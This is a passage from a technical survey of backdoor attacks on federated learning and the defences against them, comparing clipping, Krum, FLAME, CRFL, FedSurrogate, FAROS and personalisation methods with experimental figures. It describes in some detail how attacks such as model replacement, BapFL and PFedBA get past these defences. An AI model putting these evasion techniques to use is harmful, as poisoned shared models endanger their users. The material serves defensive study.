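Here $\Delta_i$ is the update from client $i$, $\|\Delta_i\|$ is its length and $M$ is the limit. The server shrinks any update longer than $M$ to length $M$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

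In the earlier example of model replacement with 100 clients, the attacker multiplied an update of +0.12 by 100 and sent +12, which moved the parameter from 0.50 to 0.62. Suppose the original update was about as long as an honest one, and the server uses that length as its limit. The scaled update is 100 times too long, so the server divides it by 100, which turns +12 back into +0.12. The attacker's weight in the average is again about 1/100, so the parameter moves by only 0.0012, to 0.5012.

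Clipping doesn't change an update's direction, so the attacker still pushes the model slightly towards the backdoor. An attacker can repeat this in every round that includes them, and many malicious clients can do it together in one round. The attack succeeds if these updates build the backdoor faster than honest training overwrites it.

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker, who took part in every round and knew the clipping limit, tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. With 30 equally weighted clients and a limit of 3, one attacker can move the global model by at most 0.1 per round.

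This test was easier for the defence than the one by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, because honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits. Training on those examples worked directly against the backdoor.

### Adding noise

The server can also add random noise to mask small changes that clipping lets through. In the same experiment, a little noise made the limit of 5 more effective without much loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues call this "weak" differential privacy because the noise is too small to give a useful privacy guarantee. They had no general method for choosing the limit or the amount of noise.

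Clipping and noise are less effective on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) tested three backdoors on Reddit comments. With clipping alone, the backdoors still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time. Adding a little noise reduced the success rates of two of them to 57% and 55%. Adding enough noise for a real privacy guarantee reduced all three rates to between 43% and 55%. In another experiment, however, this much noise clearly lowered accuracy on the main task.

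Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their backdoor still worked despite clipping and noise when attackers made up at least 5% of the participants in a round, or 50 out of 1,000. Clipping and noise strong enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

How serious this is depends on the number of clients. If an attacker controls 0.1% of the phones in a service, a random round of 1,000 phones includes one malicious phone on average, and a round with 50 is practically impossible. In a group of 20 hospitals, one compromised hospital is 5% of the clients. Phone keyboards already have some of this protection, because training with differential privacy clips updates and adds noise.

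### Krum and trimmed mean

Some defences replace the average instead of clipping the updates that go into it. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single malicious client can force any weighted average to any value, if it knows the other updates and can send one of any size. Replacing the average with the update closest to all the others doesn't solve the problem, because one attacker can send an extreme update that shifts the centre of the group, and a second can send an update at the new centre, which is then chosen.

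Krum scores each client's update by adding up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and up to $f$ of them are malicious. More distant updates don't affect the score. The server uses only the update with the lowest total.

Suppose five clients send updates of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.07 and 12 for a model with one parameter, and the server allows for one attacker. Krum scores each update by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The update of 0.03 has the lowest score, 0.0002, so Krum uses it. The plain average of all five would be 2.43.

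Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so at most 48 of 100 clients can be malicious. The proof also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and that their updates vary little. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, the proof requires the correct update to be at least about 21 times as long as an honest client's typical deviation from it. Phones with non-IID data are unlikely to meet that condition.

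*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly different version of Krum without assuming identical data. It limits the squared error to $\kappa$ times the honest updates' average squared distance from their own mean, where

$$\kappa = 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

For 100 clients, $\kappa$ is 6.75 with 10 attackers and 18 with 40. The guarantee weakens as the number of attackers grows or as honest clients differ more from one another.

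Krum also discards most of the clients' work. Multi-Krum instead averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, and people often prefer it because it performs better in practice. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, with error limits never worse than Krum's. Both rules compare every pair of updates, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 clients and about 21 million for the 6,500 places in a round of Google's Japanese keyboard training.

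Trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values, removes the same number from each end and averages the rest. In the five-client example, it removes 0.02 and 12 and averages the others to get 0.047, close to the honest average of 0.04. According to *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019), this rule works only if fewer than half of the clients are malicious and the server knows how many are malicious. An attacker can still shift the result by sending values near the edge of the honest range.

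*Decoding FL Defenses*, a review of 50 published defences, retested trimmed mean against untargeted poisoning by 20% of clients. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST's handwritten digits, but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. On pictures of clothing, making the clients' data more uneven lowered accuracy from 80% to 59% under attack, but only from 88% to 86% without one. Uneven data spreads out the honest updates, so malicious updates can deviate further without standing out.

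### Discarding outliers with FLAME

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) combines filtering, clipping and noise to stop backdoors. The server first compares the directions of the updates. Scaling an update changes only its length, so it doesn't affect this comparison. A clustering algorithm then looks for a group of similar updates from more than half of the clients, and the server discards the rest.

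Earlier methods split the updates into two groups and always rejected the smaller one, even when nobody was attacking. An attacker could also get past them by having some clients send random updates, which formed their own group and left the backdoored updates in the same group as the honest ones. FLAME avoids this by treating every update outside the majority group as an outlier.

The server next clips the remaining updates to the median length of all updates, including the discarded ones. If most clients are honest, attackers cannot push this median above the length of the longest honest update. The limit also falls as honest updates get shorter during training, whereas a fixed limit would become too loose. Finally, the server adds noise proportional to the median to weaken any backdoor whose update was similar enough to honest ones to pass the filter.

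Unlike Google's 2019 system, FLAME gives every client the same weight, because clients can lie about how much data they have.

Nguyen and colleagues calculated how much noise FLAME would need to remove a backdoor, but they proved their result only for linear models and relied on experiments for neural networks. FLAME can fail if attackers control most of the clients in a round, because the majority group of updates it keeps may then be theirs.

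### What CRFL guarantees

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) offers a guarantee about individual predictions. For a given input, it calculates how large a change attackers could have made to their training examples without changing the model's answer.

In each round, the server averages the updates as usual, then clips the global model's parameters and adds noise to them. After training, it makes 1,000 copies of the model, adds different random noise to each, and classifies each input by a vote among the copies. Clipping and noise limit how far poisoning can move the model from the one clean training would have produced. If the winning class leads by a large enough margin, a difference that small cannot change the result.

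With one attacker, the size of change that the guarantee covers is roughly

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,L\,w\,\gamma\,\tau\,\lambda\,q}\,\sqrt{-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}$$

The shares of votes for the winner and the runner-up are $p_A$ and $p_B$, with a margin for sampling error, and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. The terms below the line measure the attack's strength:

- $w$ is the attacker's weight in the average, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the attacker scales the update.
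- $\tau$ is the number of local training steps, and $\lambda$ is their learning rate.
- $q$ is the poisoned share of each batch.
- $L$ limits how much a change in the data can alter a training step.

(The full formula also includes a term for honest training after the attack, which is practically 1 in the paper's settings.)

The paper's MNIST settings include 20 clients, noise of 0.01, a scaling factor of 10 and 5% poisoned examples. If the winner gets 70% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, $r$ is about 1.29. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white has length 1 and changing two has length 1.41, so the guarantee covers a one-pixel trigger but not a trigger of two fully changed pixels. A common trigger in experiments, a white three-by-three-pixel square on a black background, has length 3. Doubling the scaling factor or the number of attackers halves $r$.

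The guarantee also holds only if all attackers strike in the same single round and train honestly in every other. The proof requires a convex loss, one without separate valleys in which training could get stuck. Xie and colleagues therefore tested simple linear classifiers, which meet this requirement, while neural networks generally do not. Their calculations also count the change to a picture but not the false label the attacker attaches to it. A phone would have to run up to 1,000 copies of the model for every prediction, which may be acceptable for a small classifier but not for a large one.

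### FedSurrogate and FAROS

Two defences from 2026 try to filter out backdoors while discarding fewer honest updates. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) is based on the observation that a backdoor tends to affect only a few layers of a network. In each round, the server finds the five layers in which clients' updates differ most in direction, and uses only those layers to sort clients into a trusted group and a suspected group. It then rechecks both groups, using scores built up over several rounds, to catch attackers it had trusted and clear honest clients it had suspected. For each client it still considers malicious, it replaces the suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client, and gives the repaired update 0.3 times the normal weight.

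The test used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and unevenly distributed data. The table gives attack success and clean accuracy averaged over three backdoor attacks. The false-positive rate is the share of honest clients that the server wrongly flagged. AlignIns, another recent filter, compares the directions and signs of updates.

| Dataset | Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | False positives |
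| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | None (FedAvg) | 81.9% | 90.1% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | FLAME | 1.8% | 83.3% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlignIns | 60.7% | 87.6% | 40–42% |
| CIFAR-10 | FedSurrogate | 1.8% | 87.7% | 5–9% |
| CIFAR-100 | None (FedAvg) | 76.6% | 69.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | FLAME | 0.3% | 56.8% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | AlignIns | 0.2% | 65.4% | 6–29% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedSurrogate | 0.2% | 66.7% | 2–8% |

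FedSurrogate stopped the backdoors about as well as FLAME did and lost much less accuracy. It also kept attack success below 2.6% against three attacks that poison only selected layers or imitate honest updates. Abacha and colleagues designed two of these attacks to defeat their own defence. One of the three raised the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%.

FedSurrogate assumes that most clients are honest, but in practice it needs more than a bare majority. Attack success was below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, then rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%.

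*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) amplifies the largest numbers in each update to make a hidden backdoor easier to detect. It amplifies them more when the updates are similar, since a careful attacker may be imitating honest clients, and less when the updates already differ widely. The server then finds a core group of clients whose updates most resemble the others, averages that group's updates and keeps the clients whose updates are closest to the average.

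The simulation had 200 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. The "constrain-and-scale" attack in the table keeps the backdoored model close to the current global model. The edge-case attack does this too, and uses unusual inputs that honest clients rarely have.

| Dataset and attack | Success, no defence | Success, Multi-Krum | Success, FAROS | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, FAROS |
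| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, model replacement | 65.2% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, constrain-and-scale | 13.9% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 87.4% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10, edge-case | 63.7% | 56.7% | 2.7% | 88.2% | 85.9% |
| Digits, model replacement | 95.7% | 35.9% | 1.8% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Digits, constrain-and-scale | 53.2% | 14.2% | 2.2% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Digits, edge-case | 88.4% | 30.0% | 3.8% | 99.1% | 98.8% |

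Multi-Krum did worse than using no defence in one test. An attacker whose update stays close to the others can get a good score, while an honest client with unusual data gets a bad one.

The FAROS figures are a little uncertain because the paper's text gives success rates two percentage points higher for both edge-case tests. Hu and colleagues report no false-positive rates. Their algorithm keeps a fixed number of clients, so it discards honest updates even when nobody is attacking, unless it keeps every client in the round.

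### How far to trust the tests

Good results in such tests are common, but *Decoding FL Defenses* gives reasons to be wary of them. About 30% of the 50 works it examined used only MNIST, where even trimmed mean looks strong. About half used data spread evenly across clients, and about 40% tried only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels. Only 24% simulated cross-device learning, and only 4% measured accuracy for each client.

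The reviewers also designed an adaptive attack against FLDetector, a defence that predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose updates don't match the prediction. Under FedAvg on MNIST, FLDetector missed every malicious client in this attack, whether attackers made up 5% or 20% of the total.

However, realistic scale can help the defender. In a simulation with about 300,000 Stack Overflow users, an untargeted attack had no effect on plain averaging when attackers controlled less than 2% of clients. The review's own experiments did not include backdoors, which may need far fewer attackers.

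FedSurrogate and FAROS avoid some of these mistakes. Both use uneven data and go beyond MNIST, and Abacha and colleagues tested attackers who knew their defence. However, both papers test only image classifiers, and neither measures accuracy for each client. FedSurrogate's largest test had 100 clients, and its scores work best when the same clients return every round. The evidence therefore applies better to a group of organisations than to a phone service.

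### The cost to honest clients

FLAME had a false-positive rate of 32%, so it discarded about five of the 16 honest clients in a typical round. That left 11, the smallest group its rule allows when there are 20 clients. With FLAME, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3.6 percentage points lower than with plain averaging under attack when clients had similar data, and 6.7 points lower when their data was uneven. With FedSurrogate, it was 0.9 and 2.4 points lower.

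An average can hide whether the harm falls mostly on a few clients. As with the false alarms discussed earlier, a filter may keep flagging the same unusual clients, such as a hospital that treats a rare disease. The papers report how many honest clients their filters flagged, but not whether these were usually the same ones.

Clipping is gentler on unusual clients because it keeps the direction of their updates, though it may shrink them. Krum is the harshest because it uses only one client's update per round. Personalised models, in which each client keeps some parameters of its own, may suit unusual clients better.

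### Which defences work with secure aggregation

Krum, trimmed mean, FLAME, FedSurrogate and FAROS all compare individual updates, so they don't work with ordinary secure aggregation. CRFL should work without changes, because it clips the global model and adds noise to it after the server has combined the updates.

Clipping individual updates is harder. Phones can clip their own updates before encrypting them, but a compromised phone can skip this step. Sun and colleagues suggest requiring each phone to provide a range proof, a cryptographic check of the update's size like the one in *VeilFL*. Doing this efficiently was still an open problem in 2019.

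Filtering needs heavier cryptography. Nguyen and colleagues designed a version of FLAME that uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without any of them seeing the private inputs. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) is a secure aggregation scheme designed to protect privacy and resist malicious clients. Google's newer system may be simpler, since an approved program could clip or filter individual contributions as well as trace them.

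## Keeping part of the model on each device

Robust averaging tries to keep a backdoor out of the global model. Personalised federated learning instead gives each client its own model, so a backdoor in the shared part may not work on every device. Researchers developed it mainly to improve accuracy on non-IID data, because one model rarely suits every client equally well. The server does not need to compare individual updates, so personalised federated learning, unlike Krum or FLAME, should work with ordinary secure aggregation.

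### Sharing the whole model or only some layers

The simplest form of personalisation is fine-tuning. The server trains a global model as usual, and each client then continues to train its copy on its own data. Another method, Ditto, keeps two models on each client. The client trains a copy of the global model and returns the update to the server. It also trains a personal model, which never leaves the device, by minimising

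$$L_i(\theta_i) + \lambda\,\|\theta_i - \theta_g\|$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the parameters of client $i$'s personal model, $\theta_g$ those of the global model, and $L_i$ the loss on the client's own data. The second term penalizes the personal model for moving away from the global model. A large $\lambda$ keeps the two models almost identical, while with $\lambda = 0$ the personal model gets nothing from other clients.

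Fine-tuning and Ditto share the whole model, so anything the global model has learned can reach every client. Other methods share only some of its layers. Most of an image network is a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers that describe its contents. A final layer, the classifier, turns those numbers into a label. FedRep shares the extractor and keeps the classifier on the device. In each round, a client trains its classifier with the extractor fixed, then the extractor with the classifier fixed, and sends back only the change to the extractor.

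FedBN keeps the batch normalisation layers local and shares everything else. These layers sit between the others and rescale each number $z$ that passes through them to roughly

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

The values $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of the number's average and spread, and the client learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in training. A hospital whose scanner produces dark images could use these layers to correct for the darkness without changing the shared layers.

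### Six methods against four triggers

In *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) carried out the first detailed study of backdoors in personalised systems, running 600 experiments with six personalisation methods and four kinds of trigger. They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 100 clients and used handwritten characters from 200 others. The server selected a tenth of the clients in each of 1,000 rounds.

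Only one client was malicious, and it took part in every tenth round, about as often as random selection would pick it. The attacker could change the client's data but not its software. For most triggers, the attacker poisoned half of the client's training images, which on CIFAR-10 came to 275 of the 50,000 images, or 0.55%.

One trigger was a small grid of pixels in the corner of the picture. Another was a faint image of Hello Kitty over the whole picture, and a third was a faint wave pattern. The last was an unaltered but unusual image, such as a photograph of a Southwest Airlines plane.

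The Hello Kitty trigger worked best on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-18, the larger of two networks, it succeeded 97.5% of the time under FedAvg and 95.6% under Ditto. For the smaller network, the paper's text gives over 90%, but its table gives about 77%. FedRep reduced the success rate to below 20% for this trigger and below 10% for the others. FedBN kept all four triggers below 20% on ResNet-18. None of the attacks noticeably changed accuracy on clean inputs.

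Among the methods that share the whole model, only pFedMe seemed to help. It resembles Ditto but updates the global model less often during local training, which gives the attacker fewer chances to insert the trigger. When Qin and colleagues doubled local training, the attack success rate rose by 15%. Ditto became slightly more resistant when they reduced $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01, but learned much more slowly.

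The next experiment tested the Hello Kitty trigger on plain averaging with four standard defences. Clipping updates to a length of 1 had no effect. Lowering the limit to 0.5 made the attack less successful but also greatly reduced clean accuracy. Krum had the same drawback, as did adding enough noise to weaken the attack. Multi-Krum, which averaged seven of the ten updates, kept more of the accuracy but did not stop the backdoor. FedRep gave similar or better protection and stayed accurate.

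### Why a clean classifier can ignore the trigger

FedRep's shared extractor learns the trigger. When Qin and colleagues plotted the extractor's output for pictures from several clients, most of the backdoored pictures formed a single cluster. But an honest client trains its classifier only on clean pictures, so the classifier never learns to connect that cluster with the attacker's label.

Suppose an extractor produces three numbers, for "hull", "wheels" and "trigger", and the attacker wants ships with the trigger labelled as trucks. A triggered picture of a ship gives 1 for hull, 0 for wheels and 1 for trigger. An honest classifier scores "ship" as three times hull and "truck" as three times wheels. The scores are 3 and 0, so it answers "ship". The attacker's classifier also adds five times trigger to the truck score, which makes it 5, and answers "truck". If the server averages classifiers,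 some of that extra weight reaches everyone. If classifiers stay local, it remains on the attacker's device. (A real extractor's numbers rarely have such tidy meanings.)

*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by swapping parts between two networks that read handwritten digits, one clean and one backdoored. The combined network gave the attacker's answer on all triggered images when only the classifier was backdoored, but on just 10% when only the extractor was, no more than the entirely clean network did. The classifier was half of a four-layer network, so this is weaker evidence about keeping only the final layer of a large network on each device.

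FedBN's protection depends on differences between clients. Qin and colleagues suggest that each client's normalisation layers rescale values differently, so a pattern that activates certain neurons on the attacker's device fails to activate them on other devices. They tested this by giving every client the same mix of classes, which should make the normalisation layers more alike. The attack success rate rose, and FedBN no longer gave any protection on ResNet-18.

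The learned values $\gamma$ and $\beta$ seem to matter most. Keeping only these values on the device protected clients even better than FedBN did. When clients kept only $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on the device, the attack success rate on ResNet-18 rose to 90%.

### Resetting the last layer

In these experiments, fine-tuning on clean data did not weaken the backdoor, and even 50 passes over each client's data left the attack's success rate unchanged. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because each client has too few clean examples. Clean pictures also don't contain the trigger, so a model can fit them and still respond to the trigger.

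They therefore proposed Simple-Tuning. After federated training ends, each client resets the classifier layer to random parameters and retrains it on its own data, leaving the rest of the network fixed. This takes ten passes over the data and much less computation than training the whole model. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, and "small" refers to a simple network with two convolutional layers.

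| Network and method | Trigger | Success before | Last layer retrained, no reset | Simple-Tuning | Clean accuracy, before and after Simple-Tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, FedAvg | Pixel grid | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% | 78.1%, 80.9% |
| ResNet-18, FedAvg | Hello Kitty | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% | 78.1%, 81.1% |
| Small, FedAvg | Pixel grid | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% | 74.4%, 76.0% |
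| Small, FedAvg | Hello Kitty | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% | 74.5%, 76.1% |
| ResNet-18, Ditto | Pixel grid | 85.1% | 86.2% | 38.9% | 76.5%, 80.8% |
| ResNet-18, Ditto | Hello Kitty | 95.6% | 95.7% | 47.1% | 76.6%, 81.2% |
| Small, Ditto | Pixel grid | 71.2% | 72.6% | 5.6% | 77.9%, 76.7% |
| Small, Ditto | Hello Kitty | 76.8% | 77.1% | 17.4% | 77.8%, 76.8% |

The reset is needed, since retraining the same layer without it hardly helped. Clean accuracy also rose in six of the eight cases, probably because the new classifier suits the client's own mix of pictures.

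On ResNet-18, however, the trigger still worked 39% to 47% of the time. The extractor had probably learned to produce some of the same numbers for triggered pictures as for real pictures of the attacker's class, so even a new classifier trained on clean data would often choose that class.

### Attacks that target the shared layers

*BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that deliberately creates this effect. The attacker first trains a classifier on clean data, as an honest client would. It then holds the classifier fixed and trains only the shared layers on triggered pictures, until the pictures' features resemble those of the target class. In the earlier example, the extractor would give a triggered ship 0 for hull and 1 for wheels, and every honest client's classifier would label it a truck. The attacker also adds random noise to its own classifier during this training,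 so the attack works on a range of slightly different classifiers.

BapFL was tested on FedPer, which resembles FedRep but trains the extractor and the classifier together. The test used 50 clients, two of them malicious. The table gives attack success rates for three image datasets. A lower $\alpha$ again means more uneven data.

| Images | $\alpha$ = 0.1 | $\alpha$ = 0.5 (default) | $\alpha$ = 3 |
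| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 46.8% | 94.2% | 99.96% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 35.6% | 80.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.3% | 58.9% | 68.3% |

Ordinary data poisoning succeeded 14.4% of the time on MNIST at the default setting, and multiplying the attacker's update by five raised this to 37.2%. Local classifiers therefore stop older attacks much better than they stop BapFL. They also protect better when clients' data differ more, because the attacker can then infer less about other clients' classifiers from its own.

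The test favoured the attackers because, once the model had become accurate, both of them took part in every round. The server selected only five clients per round, so they supplied 40% of the updates. With a single attacker in every round, the success rates were still 90%, 74% and 54%. BapFL remained effective when the attackers attacked every eighth round but became much weaker when they attacked every sixteenth. Adding the scaling step largely restored its effectiveness, with success rates of 84%, 70% and 46%.

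Simple-Tuning only reduced BapFL's success rate on MNIST from 94.2% to 88.7%. This makes sense because the honest clients' classifiers were already clean, and resetting them leaves the poisoned extractor unchanged. Multi-Krum reduced the rate to 9.2%, but a version of BapFL that limited how far the poisoned training could move the shared layers succeeded 70.6% of the time.

Ye and colleagues also found that FedBN gave almost no protection even against ordinary data poisoning, which contradicts Qin and colleagues' findings. The results may differ because Qin and colleagues had one attacker among ten participants in every tenth round, while Ye and colleagues had two among five in every round.

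PFedBA, from *Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024), instead optimises the trigger. It searches for a pattern that makes learning the backdoor as similar as possible to learning the ordinary task. Training on triggered pictures then changes the model in much the same way as training on clean ones, so a client's local training does little to erase the backdoor. The attack's update also looks more like an honest client's.

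The tests covered ten personalisation methods and used 100 clients, ten of them malicious. Without defences, PFedBA succeeded more than 80% of the time in every case. The table compares it with ordinary poisoning, in which the same ten clients train on backdoored data with a fixed trigger.

| Data | FedRep, no attack | Fine-tuning, ordinary poisoning | FedRep, ordinary poisoning | FedRep, PFedBA |
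| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10.2% | 49.6% | 29.1% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 7.2% | 43.7% | 59.8% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 1.4% | 82.0% | 84.9% | 99.9% |
| N-BaIoT (network traffic) | 10.0% | 92.7% | 61.0% | 100% |

Even ordinary poisoning succeeded far more often in the study by Lyu and colleagues than in the one by Qin and colleagues, where FedRep kept its success rate below 20%. Lyu and colleagues used ten times as many attackers and a larger trigger, a square covering a sixteenth of each photograph. FedRep was safer than fine-tuning on two of their datasets and slightly or clearly worse on the other two. A local classifier therefore seems to protect well against one weak attacker but unreliably against several.

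Model replacement, by contrast, hardly worked against FedRep. It succeeded 3% to 16% of the time, close to the rates without an attack.

Adding server-side defences to FedRep did not stop PFedBA. With Multi-Krum, trimmed mean, FLAME or DnC, the attack succeeded 87% to 92% of the time on clothing images and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-10. When clients used two published tools to clean their own models, it succeeded 77% and 85% of the time on clothing images. With 5% malicious clients instead of 10%, its success rate still exceeded 70%.

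PFedBA searches for a pattern that the current model already tends to label as the attacker wants, so its trigger may work partly like an adversarial example. Some of its success could come from weaknesses the model would have had without any poisoning. If so, cleaning the training data would not fully solve the problem either.

The paper's results for FedBN are hard to interpret. On both sets of photographs, most of the FedBN results match the fine-tuning results to the decimal, for both clean accuracy and attack success. This would happen if the network had no batch normalisation layers to keep local.

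### When most clients are malicious

FL-PLAS divides the model the same way as FedRep, but to defend against attacks rather than to improve accuracy. The server doesn't try to identify malicious clients, so FL-PLAS, unlike Krum and FLAME, doesn't need most clients to be honest.

Zhang and colleagues tested it with 100 clients, and the server selected 30 of them per round. The table shows the results when 90% of the clients were malicious. The attackers used a small mark in the corner of the picture, green cars labelled as birds, or unusual photographs of planes labelled as trucks.

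| Data and trigger | Success, FedAvg | Success, FLAME | Success, FL-PLAS | Clean accuracy, FedAvg | Clean accuracy, FL-PLAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, mark | 100% | 100% | 10% | 97% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, mark | 35% | 21% | 5% | 65% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100, mark | 49% | 83% | 1% | 34% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, green cars | 46% | 61% | 0.4% | 76% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, unusual planes | 84% | 100% | 47% | 69% | 75% |

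These results are impressive for such a simple change, except on the unusual planes, which still fooled the honest clients' models almost half the time. But the attackers used ordinary poisoning and did not try to make triggered pictures resemble the target class to an honest classifier. Zhang and colleagues did not test BapFL or PFedBA, which both work with far fewer malicious clients.

The number of shared layers also matters. With 90% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, sharing 12 layers instead of 11 raised attack success from 11% to 37% and improved clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. (A final row in the paper's table, labelled "classifier", gives a success rate of zero. It does not fit this pattern, and the paper does not explain it.)

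Ye and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an 11-layer network. Sharing six layers instead of seven lowered the success of older attacks by over 40% and accuracy by about one percentage point, but the BapFL attack still succeeded 58.9% of the time. Sharing too few layers made the model much less accurate.

### Ordinary triggers that survive

More recent studies are less encouraging about personalisation, even when the attacker uses a simple trigger. *DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) attacked FedBN with ten malicious clients out of 100. Its new trigger, which subtly alters the whole picture instead of a small patch, succeeded 96.8% of the time on CIFAR-10. But an ordinary patch succeeded 94.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and between 92% and 98% on the three other datasets, so FedBN gave almost no protection in this test even against the simple trigger.

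The new trigger was harder to remove than the ordinary patch. When Birhan and colleagues applied a published cleaning method to one network, the success rate fell to 90% for the new trigger and 59% for the ordinary patch. On another network, it fell to 66% and 10%, respectively. Unlike BapFL, the new attack worked about equally well whether clients had similar or very different data, with success rates of 96% to 97%.

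*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a 2026 survey, reports that backdoors in federated meta-learning survive fine-tuning on clean data. In federated meta-learning, clients jointly train a starting model that each can adapt with a few examples.

In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) simulated four airlines that jointly train a model to predict engine failures from sensor readings, a setting in which a backdoor could endanger lives. One compromised airline trained the model to treat an engine as healthy whenever a certain temperature reading was unusually low at the end of the record. Under FedAvg, the model missed the fault in 94.9% of triggered cases. On clean data, its error in predicting an engine's remaining life was 16.9 flights, compared with 16.6 without an attack, which is well within normal variation.

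FedRep alone gave no protection. The trigger uses a sensor that honest airlines also rely on to detect faults, so their own classifiers probably already treat a low temperature as a sign of health. The attacker only has to exaggerate this existing connection in the shared layers.

Mitra and colleagues then combined FedRep with Krum, which selected one airline's version of the shared layers in each round. This reduced the attack's success rate to 2.8% and slightly lowered accuracy. The success rate was 4.2% with six airlines and 14.7% on harder data, where engines flew under six different operating conditions. Krum alone had already reduced the rate to 6.4% in the original test, so most of the protection came from Krum. The researchers warn that an attacker who designed an update to get past Krum would probably succeed. Unlike FedRep alone, the combination is also incompatible with ordinary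 secure aggregation.

### Enough data on every device

A local classifier can learn only from its owner's data. In the experiments with $\alpha$ of 0.5 or less, a client typically had many examples of two or three classes and few or none of the rest. A hospital's classifier would therefore be unable to recognise a disease the hospital had never treated, even if the shared layers had learned the disease's features from other hospitals. Accuracy tests on each client's own data may not reveal this, because those data rarely include the disease.

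Organisations with enough data can benefit from keeping part of the model local. In the engine study, each airline had the records of 50 engines, and FedRep reduced the average prediction error from 17.95 flights to 15.02. The reduction was only 0.74 flights on the harder data, where each airline had to deal with six operating conditions by itself.

This approach is harder to use on phones. In Google's Japanese keyboard run, most phones never contributed and the rest did so rarely. Under FedRep, a phone that had never taken part would have no trained classifier, and the classifier on a phone that had taken part long ago might no longer match the shared layers. Each phone would have to train its classifier after receiving the finished model, much as Simple-Tuning does. For a keyboard, the classifier has to choose among thousands of words, many of which a given user has never typed.

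The final layer's share of the model also varies. Zhang and colleagues report that it holds 0.05% to 0.38% of the parameters in five common image networks, so keeping it local has little effect on what clients learn from one another. In their small digit-reading network, where two of the four layers were local, clean accuracy fell even without an attack.

Personalised models are also harder to test. With FedRep, the server never has a complete model. Engineers can test the shared layers with their own classifier, but the results may not apply to classifiers trained on users' data. An average success rate of 50% could mean that a trigger works half the time on every device, or always on half of them and never on the rest. Tests on a few devices could miss a backdoor that works only on some users' models.

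Personalised models also make reported errors harder to investigate. When every device has the same model, an engineer who receives a misclassified picture can reproduce the error on any copy. With personalised models, the error may depend on a classifier that exists only on the user's phone and was trained on data the engineer cannot see.

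## Training in groups or between neighbours instead of with one global model

Personalised methods such as FedRep still send shared layers to every client, so an attack such as BapFL can reach all of them. Other designs have no model that all clients share. Some divide the clients into groups, each with its own model. Others have no server, and each client exchanges models with a few neighbours.

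### What a group boundary does

Suppose 1,000 clients train one model, all with equal weight in every round. A malicious client contributes 1/1,000 of the average and can affect all 1,000 clients. If the server splits them into ten equal groups that never exchange anything, the same client can affect only the 100 members of its own group, but it contributes 1/100 of that group's average, ten times as much as before. To replace the group's model, it has to multiply its update by 100 instead of 1,000, and only 99 honest clients remain to overwrite the backdoor.

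Random selection doesn't remove this trade-off. Suppose a service has 10 million phones and selects 300 per round. If it splits the phones into ten groups and still selects 300 in total, each group averages only 30 updates, so a malicious update has ten times the weight. If it selects 300 phones from each group, a malicious phone's weight stays the same, but the server selects it ten times as often.

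Grouping also helps less when there are several attackers. If ten malicious clients are assigned at random to ten groups, on average six or seven of the groups will contain at least one.

A group boundary may not stop adversarial examples at all, since Kim and colleagues found that they also transfer between separately trained models.

### Grouping clients by their data

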